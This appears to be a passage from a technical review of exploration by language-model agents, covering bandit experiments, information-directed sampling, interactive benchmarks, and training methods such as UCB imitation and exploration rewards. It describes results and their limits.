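Posterior sampling, like an agent that imitates informed experts, never takes an action that cannot be optimal, no matter how much the action would reveal. In Wordle, the agent enters only words that could be the answer. In Arumugam and Griffiths's example, it therefore tested only two unknown letters at a time, when a word that couldn't be the answer would have tested more.

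A bandit with 11 actions illustrates the problem. One of actions 1 to 10 gives a reward of 1, and the other nine give nothing. Action 0 gives a reward of 1 divided by twice the number of the best action, so a reward of 0.125 reveals that the best action is number 4. Posterior sampling never chooses action 0 and tries the others one by one, failing an average of 4.5 times before it finds the best action. Using action 0 once and then the best action loses only about 0.85 in reward on average.

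Information-directed sampling is a method designed for such cases. It chooses actions to minimise

(expected regret)² / (expected information gain)

At the start, action 0 has an expected regret of 0.85 and reveals everything, an information gain of log 10, or about 2.3. Its ratio is about 0.32. Any other action has an expected regret of 0.9 and an information gain of about 0.33, for a ratio of 2.5, so the method picks action 0.

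Arumugam and Griffiths built a version in which language models estimate the two quantities for every action. In all ten runs of this bandit, it chose action 0 first and the best action from then on. It also beat posterior sampling on the combination lock. It accounts only for what the agent would learn at the next step, which is enough here but would miss a test whose result comes later. It also needs two estimates per action, which takes a lot of computation when there are many actions.

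Explicit algorithms can also take more tokens to run. On the lock, the posterior sampler used more than Reflexion or In-Context Reinforcement Learning, probably because GPT-4o tended to list every remaining code. The sampler still had lower regret after the same number of tokens. In Wordle, where there are too many words to list, it used about as many tokens as Reflexion.

### Environments with hidden rules

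Later benchmarks test newer models on longer tasks, usually without an exploration algorithm. *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has four environments whose rules the agent must discover. In the first, switching a light may change others according to hidden logic, and the agent has 200 steps to turn them all on. In the second, the agent trades shares whose prices depend on hidden factors. The third is a power grid where the output of wind and solar plants follows unknown cycles, and the fourth is a software project with undocumented conflicts between packages.

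The table shows average results over four attempts at each of 30 tasks per environment. The trading row gives profit, and the other rows give success rates.

| Environment | People | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | 82% | 44% | 28% |
| Trading | 93% | 68% | 17% |
| Power grid | 25% | 30% | 23% |
| Software project | 78% | 66% | 63% |

People did better than the models except on the power grid, where the best model was slightly ahead on average. When the researchers stated the rules of the lights task in the prompt, the strongest models solved nearly all of it, so their difficulty was in finding the rules.

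Xu and colleagues then classified the causes of 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, allowing more than one cause per run. In 38 runs, the agent explored too little, settling on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives. In 27, it gathered the relevant information but later failed to use it, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions. In only two was it unable to plan. For most models, success rates levelled off after an early phase, so extra steps helped little.

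This is the best evidence that poor exploration limits capable models in long tasks, but it has two weaknesses. First, stating the rules removes the need to infer them as well as the need to explore, and a model may have collected enough evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion. Second, the standard prompt kept the history of actions and results but dropped the model's earlier reasoning, so a model that had planned a series of five tests would have had to work out the plan again at every step. That could make an agent explore unsystematically even if it is capable of better.

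### Measuring exploration from actions

To separate these causes, researchers need a measure of exploration that does not depend on reading the agent's reasoning. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) proposed one. It asks how much reward an ideal agent could have earned using only what the tested agent had discovered. The missing reward then splits into two parts:

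missing reward = (best possible − best with what the agent found) + (best with what the agent found − earned)

Suppose the best policy earns 10, the agent could have earned at most 6 from the places it found, and it actually earned 4. Of the 6 it missed, 4 are due to poor exploration and 2 to poor exploitation. Models with better language understanding and reasoning tended to explore better by this measure.

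In April 2026, *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* extended the idea to individual actions. The agent moves around a partly visible grid map and has to complete tasks whose dependencies are hidden. The designers can generate maps that require more exploration or more exploitation, and they count both kinds of error from the agent's moves alone. Even the leading models struggled, and different models failed in different ways. Reasoning models did better. Small changes to the harness, the program that runs the agent and builds its prompts, considerably improved both exploration and exploitation.

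That last result suggests that some apparent failures of exploration are failures of record-keeping. *MNIST-PRO* (2026), in which agents search a partly visible image, provides similar evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash went back to places it had already seen on 16.3% of its moves when the prompt contained a plain text description, but on only 6.1% when it contained a structured grid map. But a map did not help every model. Even with a map, GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 61 moves on the second level, 46% of them to places it had already visited. Claude Fable 5 searched thoroughly and rarely repeated itself.

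*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on three interactive tasks. The models explored too little, often did worse than simple rules, and gained little from a larger budget. Splitting the same budget among several independent runs improved the results, although the paper proves that it should bring no gain on these tasks. A likely explanation is lock-in, where a run gets stuck early. If a single long run has an even chance of getting stuck, the chance that four separate runs all get stuck is only one in 16. Periodic summaries of the history also helped.

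### Claude Opus 5.5 and the human experts

Results from machine-learning research look very different. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments on eight new tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The tested model describes an experiment, and a second model, the same for everyone, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

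The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

Choosing experiments well is a form of exploration, but it differs from the problem in the regret theorems because only the final result counts, as in the experiments of Karim and Keon. The agent never has to give up reward to learn something, so it does not face the conflict that makes greedy agents fail.

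A high multiplier also doesn't require exploration. The tasks were new, but the models were trained on a lot of text about machine learning and could search the internet during the attempt. If a model's first idea matched the expert's final score after four hours, its multiplier would be 10 before it had learned anything from an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 submissions from 18 models with the published literature. None contained a truly new component, and most of the efficient ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, and 72% combined known methods. Both the models and the experts therefore relied heavily on prior knowledge, and this comparison does not show that the models explored less than the experts.

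The newer models also seem to learn from their results. Older models such as o1 typically adjusted the settings of their first working solution, which resembles the lock-in seen in bandits. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts still improved after 30 hours, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1.

When the researchers withheld the validation data on four tasks and did not explain how they would score the submission, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The model had the same general knowledge of machine learning in both versions, so the drop suggests that much of its efficiency comes from good feedback. However, the drop was not statistically significant, and part of it may have occurred because the model did not know the goal.

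The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it risked treating a lucky result as an improvement. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

The most reasonable reading is that Opus 5.5 has both strong prior knowledge and some skill in learning from experiments, and that much of its performance comes from the knowledge. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found a similar division in earlier models, which were good at suggesting candidates when there were many options with meaningful descriptions, but worse than a simple linear regression at using the data to choose among options.

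Karim and Keon scrambled their protein data so that no model could answer from memory, and the models often used their measurements badly. But those models were mostly older and used little or no reasoning, whereas Opus 5.5 ran at its highest reasoning setting. A direct test would give Opus 5.5 the same budget and reasoning setting in a field with invented rules, and compare it with people who know equally little about those rules.

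## Experiments that train models to explore

The exploration rules in the earlier sections act from outside the model. Training might instead change the model's weights so that it explores without such rules.

One approach, meta-reinforcement learning, trains a model on many tasks to maximize the total reward it earns while learning each one. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) gives the example of finding a target in an unknown place. The best strategy is usually to look around in the first episode and go straight to the target in the second. A model that has learned this strategy can apply it to a new place without changing its weights.

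Such training teaches a model to explore only as much as is worthwhile in its practice runs. In the earlier two-action example, one action always gave a reward of 0.5, and the other gave a reward of 1 with probability either 3/4 or 1/4. After one failed try of the uncertain action, an agent that maximises its total reward should try it again if at least seven rounds remain, and otherwise take the certain reward. A model that has practised only on very short runs may therefore give up on the uncertain action too early in a long run.

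### Why models stop trying new buttons

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 50-round bandits with up to 20 buttons. The buttons' average rewards came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and in the main setting each reward also had random noise with the same standard deviation.

The researchers measured action coverage, the share of buttons the model pressed at least once. With ten buttons and written reasoning, the 2B model covered 40% and the two larger models 65%. Without reasoning, all three covered about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models covered 45%, whereas random presses would cover about 92%. Coverage levelled off after about ten rounds and did not rise when the researchers extended some runs to 100 rounds. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models behaved similarly.

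Schmied and colleagues call this greediness, because the models settle on the best of the few buttons they have tried. In a run this short, greediness is not always a mistake. Without noise, an agent that had tried nine of 20 buttons would give up about 16 in reward by trying the other 11, and playing the best of all 20 would earn it only about 11 more over the remaining 30 rounds. An agent that had tried four of ten buttons, as the 2B model did, would give up about 6 by trying the rest and then gain about 20.

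Small models also copied the actions that appeared most often in the prompt. To test this, the researchers generated short histories of random choices and repeated the last action up to 100 times. The 2B model picked the most frequent action 96% of the time, even though another action had earned a higher reward. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy.

The third failure is a gap between identifying the right action and taking it. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, compute each button's score and act on the result. It identified the right button in 87% of steps (their detailed breakdown adds up to about 90%). In those steps, it pressed that button only 24% of the time, and 64% of the time it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

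These two choices can differ only while some button is untried, so the gap comes mainly from the model's tendency to avoid new buttons. In one example, the model gave the untried buttons an infinite score, wrote that it would explore them later, and pressed green again. Stronger wording in the prompt did not change this. However, the test of knowledge is easy at this stage, since the model only has to notice that a button has not been pressed.

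### Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models on a pool of 512 bandits. In each round, the model wrote brief reasoning and chose a button, and the training made reasoning that led to higher rewards more likely. The researchers tested the trained models on new bandits at temperature 0, so random token sampling could not add exploration.

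The 2B model's coverage of ten buttons fell at first but had risen by about 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates, and its regret was lower. The model also became less likely to copy the most frequent action in its history. When the history contained at most ten repetitions of an action, the share of choices that went to the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%, though it stayed high after many repetitions.

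The researchers report that training lowered the 9B model's regret, but that the untrained version did better in the medium-noise comparison. They suggest that the trained model explored more and that 50 rounds were too few for the extra exploration to help, which a longer test could have checked.

Without written reasoning, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model.

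### Adding exploration to the same models

The same study is the closest experimental test of explicit exploration because it compared seven additions on the ten-button bandit. The table shows the three additions that correspond to standard exploration rules.

| Addition | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Try every button once first | Training and use | Largest improvement, at every model size |
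| Reward of 1 for each button not yet tried in the run | Training only | Coverage rose from 50% to 70% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and regret fell |
| Random button in 10% of rounds (ε-greedy) | Training and use | Minor gains in exploration, with a poor balance between coverage and regret |

The other four were shuffling the button labels, adding a summary of the history, asking the model to correct its first answer, and taking a majority vote among 16 answers. Their effects on coverage varied with the model.

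Trying every button first works so well because the models choose sensibly once they have seen each button's reward. This is practical only when there are few actions. A program cannot try every possible command for an agent that can type anything.

The result for ε-greedy choice was disappointing because it makes too few random presses. At a rate of 10%, a 50-round run contains about five. If a model would otherwise leave 3.5 of the ten buttons untried, those presses reach only about 1.4 of them on average, often too late to be useful. This experiment doesn't contradict the theorem of He and colleagues, which applies to long runs and a planner that identifies its environment from the exploratory results.

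The novelty reward is the best evidence in this study that exploration can be learned, since the program adds nothing after training. But it rewards only the first press of each button. The noise is as large as the differences between buttons, so one press gives little information, and a good agent also has to return to buttons that gave poor results at first.

### Copying an algorithm that explores

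A model can also learn to explore by imitation. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this with helping the model at run time, using 16 bandit tasks and two film-recommendation tasks in which the best film depends on the user. To help at run time, a program calculated the two parts of each action's UCB score, the estimated reward and the bonus for uncertainty, and put them in the prompt. To test imitation, the researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict the choices UCB had made in recorded runs.

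The table shows each agent's win rate, the percentage of comparisons with other combinations of model and method in which it earned significantly more. The processed history replaces the raw record with statistics or adds statistics to it. In the film tasks, these statistics include the UCB scores.

| Agent | Bandits | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, raw history | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Flash, UCB scores in the prompt | 32.2% | 46.4% |
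| Flash fine-tuned on UCB, raw history | 65.6% | 28.6% |
| Flash fine-tuned on UCB, processed history | 28.3% | 89.3% |
| UCB itself | 90.6% | 96.4% |

Fine-tuning brought Flash close to UCB on films, but that version needed a program to calculate the scores at run time. Another version, fine-tuned and tested on the raw history alone, had a win rate of only 28.6%. On the bandits, the best fine-tuned version used only the raw history. It beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose best result was 60%, but was well behind UCB.

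Even when given the scores in the Bernoulli bandits, the untrained model had chosen the best action only 14.4% of the time by round 100 and 16.8% by round 1,000, while UCB's share rose from 32.7% to 65%. The model only had to add two numbers for each action and pick the largest sum, so this looks like another gap between knowing and doing.

Nie and colleagues also estimated how regret grows by fitting the curve

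f(T) = λ · (log T)^α / (gap between the two best actions) + β · T + constant

A positive β means linear regret. Regret appeared sublinear for the fine-tuned Flash model but linear for the two small Gemma models with nearly every method. A fit over 1,000 rounds can't establish whether regret is linear, because the first term also grows roughly in proportion to T around round 1,000 if α is about 7.

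In Schmied and colleagues' experiments, models trained to imitate UCB from 32,000 recorded runs matched its regret over 50 rounds. The result was about the same whether or not the records included UCB's calculations in words. A fixed network can therefore learn to carry out this exploration rule on its own, at least in short bandits like those it trained on.

### Why the teacher's knowledge matters

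This kind of imitation differs from that in the linear-regret proof of He and colleagues, where the experts know the environment and so never need to explore. UCB chooses actions using only the record of past actions and rewards, so its choices show how to act without knowing which action is best. Nie and colleagues point out that a model copying a learning algorithm has to learn how the response to each situation changes with experience, rather than the single response a fixed policy would give.

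In the hard example, UCB tries both subgoals before repeating either. A perfect copy of UCB therefore tries the risky subgoal by the second episode in every environment. With 100 environments, however, the imitator of informed experts wastes 99 episodes on average before it first tries the risky subgoal.

The student also has access to everything that UCB's choices depend on, so there is no imitation gap. UCB's past choices contain no hidden information about the environment, so training on them does not teach a model to treat its own choices as evidence about the environment, the error that Ortega and colleagues describe. A perfect copy of UCB has the same regret bound, which holds in each environment rather than only on average.

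UCB's disadvantage is that it starts without prior knowledge. It would try all million codes in the earlier example, and every item in a shop, even if a language model could rule most of them out. In the 99 environments where the safe subgoal is best, it still occasionally returns to the risky one, and its regret grows logarithmically with time. The imitator of informed experts loses less than 0.5 in each of these environments. The decision-pretrained transformer keeps this advantage of a good prior, but it explores only because it samples from its predicted probabilities.

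### Good averages and rare disasters

A model can have low average regret and still explore poorly. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-action bandits lasting 50 rounds. Some models learned from written UCB calculations and others from reinforcement learning. On average they did about as well as UCB and posterior sampling, even in runs six times as long as those in training. The models trained with reinforcement learning transferred better to new types of reward than those trained on the calculations.

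Yet the trained models were more likely than untrained ones to abandon the best action early and never return to it. This barely affects the average in a short run, but the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If an agent gets stuck in 5% of runs and loses 0.2 per round in those runs, its expected loss is 0.5 over 50 rounds and 100 over 10,000.

One version received a reward of 1 whenever it chose the same action as UCB and 0 otherwise. It often earned more than UCB, but did so by becoming greedier and giving up on some actions after a few bad results. This is probably because UCB spends most of a run on actions that look good and only occasionally retests the others. Those retests protect UCB from permanent mistakes, but a model that skips them still agrees with UCB most of the time and so loses little reward.

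Chen and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating more than average regret. Their results fit the earlier distinction between Bayesian and worst-case regret, since training to reduce average regret does little to limit regret in improbable environments.

### Exploring before the task arrives

In longer tasks, reinforcement learning can reduce exploration. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, put agents into three text environments for up to 100 steps without giving them a task: ALFWorld; ScienceWorld, where agents carry out school-level experiments; and TextCraft, where they make objects from raw materials. The researchers used the simulators' internal data to list each environment's places, objects and possible actions, and measured the share of this list that an agent discovered.

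Qwen3-4B had an average discovery rate of 28.5%, which fell to 18.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks. The same training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 22.2% to 12.6%. GPT-4.1 reached 49.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, reached 89.5%, so one can infer little about the strongest models from the poor results of small ones.

Exploration helped only when it was thorough. Each explorer summarized what it had found, and an untrained Qwen3-4B agent then used that summary in a task. Summaries by Opus 4.5 raised the agent's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, while those by Qwen3-4B itself lowered it by 2.2 points.

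Ye and colleagues then changed the training so that the model made one attempt at pure exploration for every five attempts at a task. The reward for exploration was the share of the list that the model discovered. The table shows the resulting success rates for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the three environments.

| Training | Straight to the task | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
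| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Training on both raised success by 3.3 points without an exploration phase, and exploring first added another 2.3 points. The model trained on both also discovered more than the task-only model at every step budget tested in ALFWorld. In one bedroom, it discovered 87% of the list in 49 steps, while the task-only model stopped after one step and discovered nothing.

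Part of the improvement comes from handling errors better. In failed runs, the task-only agent repeated actions 63.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% after training on both. In one kitchen, the task-only agent kept entering the command to cool a mug in the fridge without standing at the fridge, until it ran out of steps. The combined training also made agents more robust when the researchers moved objects, changed what an action required or added similar-looking distractors.

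The exploration phase resembles the schedule that explores first and then follows the language model, but the success rates don't penalize its steps, whereas a regret analysis would. The reward is also the same for every discovery on the list, whether or not it affects later decisions. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that real environments are often too large to explore fully beforehand and suggest exploring with the task in mind.

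### When the training itself needs exploration

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. Ye and colleagues' method compares eight attempts at the same task and favours the better ones. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, 92% of groups of eight contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them about how to succeed.

*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026; a different group from RAFA's developers) describes an agent with this problem in ScienceWorld. The agent has to turn on a red light bulb that is not in the room. It keeps trying to use the bulb instead of searching for it, so its score stops improving.

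The EMPO² method has the model write tips about its past attempts and use them in some later ones. Training then teaches it to repeat the successful actions without the tips. The model also gets a reward of 1/n for reaching a new kind of state, where n is the number of similar states in its memory.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average ScienceWorld score (on a scale from −100 to 100) to 75.9, compared with 33.2 for ordinary reinforcement learning. These tests used new versions of the training tasks and no memory.

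In a further test, models trained on one task tried a different one, such as a chemistry task after an electrical one. The model trained with EMPO² started better than the one with ordinary training, and within ten steps of collecting tips its score rose by an average of 136% without any weight updates. Liu, Kim and colleagues call these results preliminary. They cover only three pairs of tasks, and percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that includes negative scores. Still, they are some evidence that a model can learn to use a memory in unfamiliar tasks.

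### Fine-tuning with a regret bound

None of the training methods described so far comes with a proof about regret. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025) provides one for ToSFiT, a method that searches a huge set for the best item, such as a protein that stays stable when heated. The language model proposes candidates, and its weights change after each result, so it is not a planner with fixed weights.

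A separate statistical model, a Gaussian process, estimates each candidate x's reward μₓ and uncertainty σₓ. If π(x) is the probability that the language model proposes x, fine-tuning tries to maximise the average of

μₓ + √(−2 · log π(x)) · σₓ

The second part is an optimistic bonus. It is about 3.0σₓ for a candidate that the model proposes with 1% probability and 1.2σₓ for one it proposes with 50%, so it favours uncertain candidates that the model rarely proposes. The policy that exactly maximises this average is close to posterior sampling.

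Their Theorem 1 bounds the Bayesian regret after T rounds by

√( C · H · T · γ ) + (sum of the gaps between the actual policy and the exact maximiser)

Here C depends only on the noise, H is the average entropy of the language model's proposals, and γ is the most information that T observations could provide about the rewards. The theorem assumes that the rewards follow a known Gaussian prior with a variance of at most 1 per candidate, and that measurements have Gaussian noise.

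H is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 20 kinds of amino acid, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100, but H is at most 300. The bound also depends on how the candidates are related. If the reward is a linear function of d features, γ grows only as d log T, so the first term grows roughly as √T. If the candidates are unrelated, testing one reveals nothing about the others, and the first term is T√(2H), which is linear in T, as long as untried candidates remain.

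The second term has the same role as the planning error in RAFA's bound. If fine-tuning stays a constant distance from the exact maximiser, regret can grow linearly. Pretraining helps by starting the model near good candidates, because a model that starts in the wrong region needs more fine-tuning to keep this term small.

In tests on written answers, proteins and quantum circuits, ToSFiT found better candidates in fewer trials than the alternatives. These included fine-tuning for expected reward without the bonus, and a version of posterior sampling done entirely through the prompt. The comparison measured the best candidate found so far rather than regret, so it does not directly test the theorem. Fast fine-tuning sometimes helped at first, but it later made the model lose useful knowledge from pretraining, and progress stalled.
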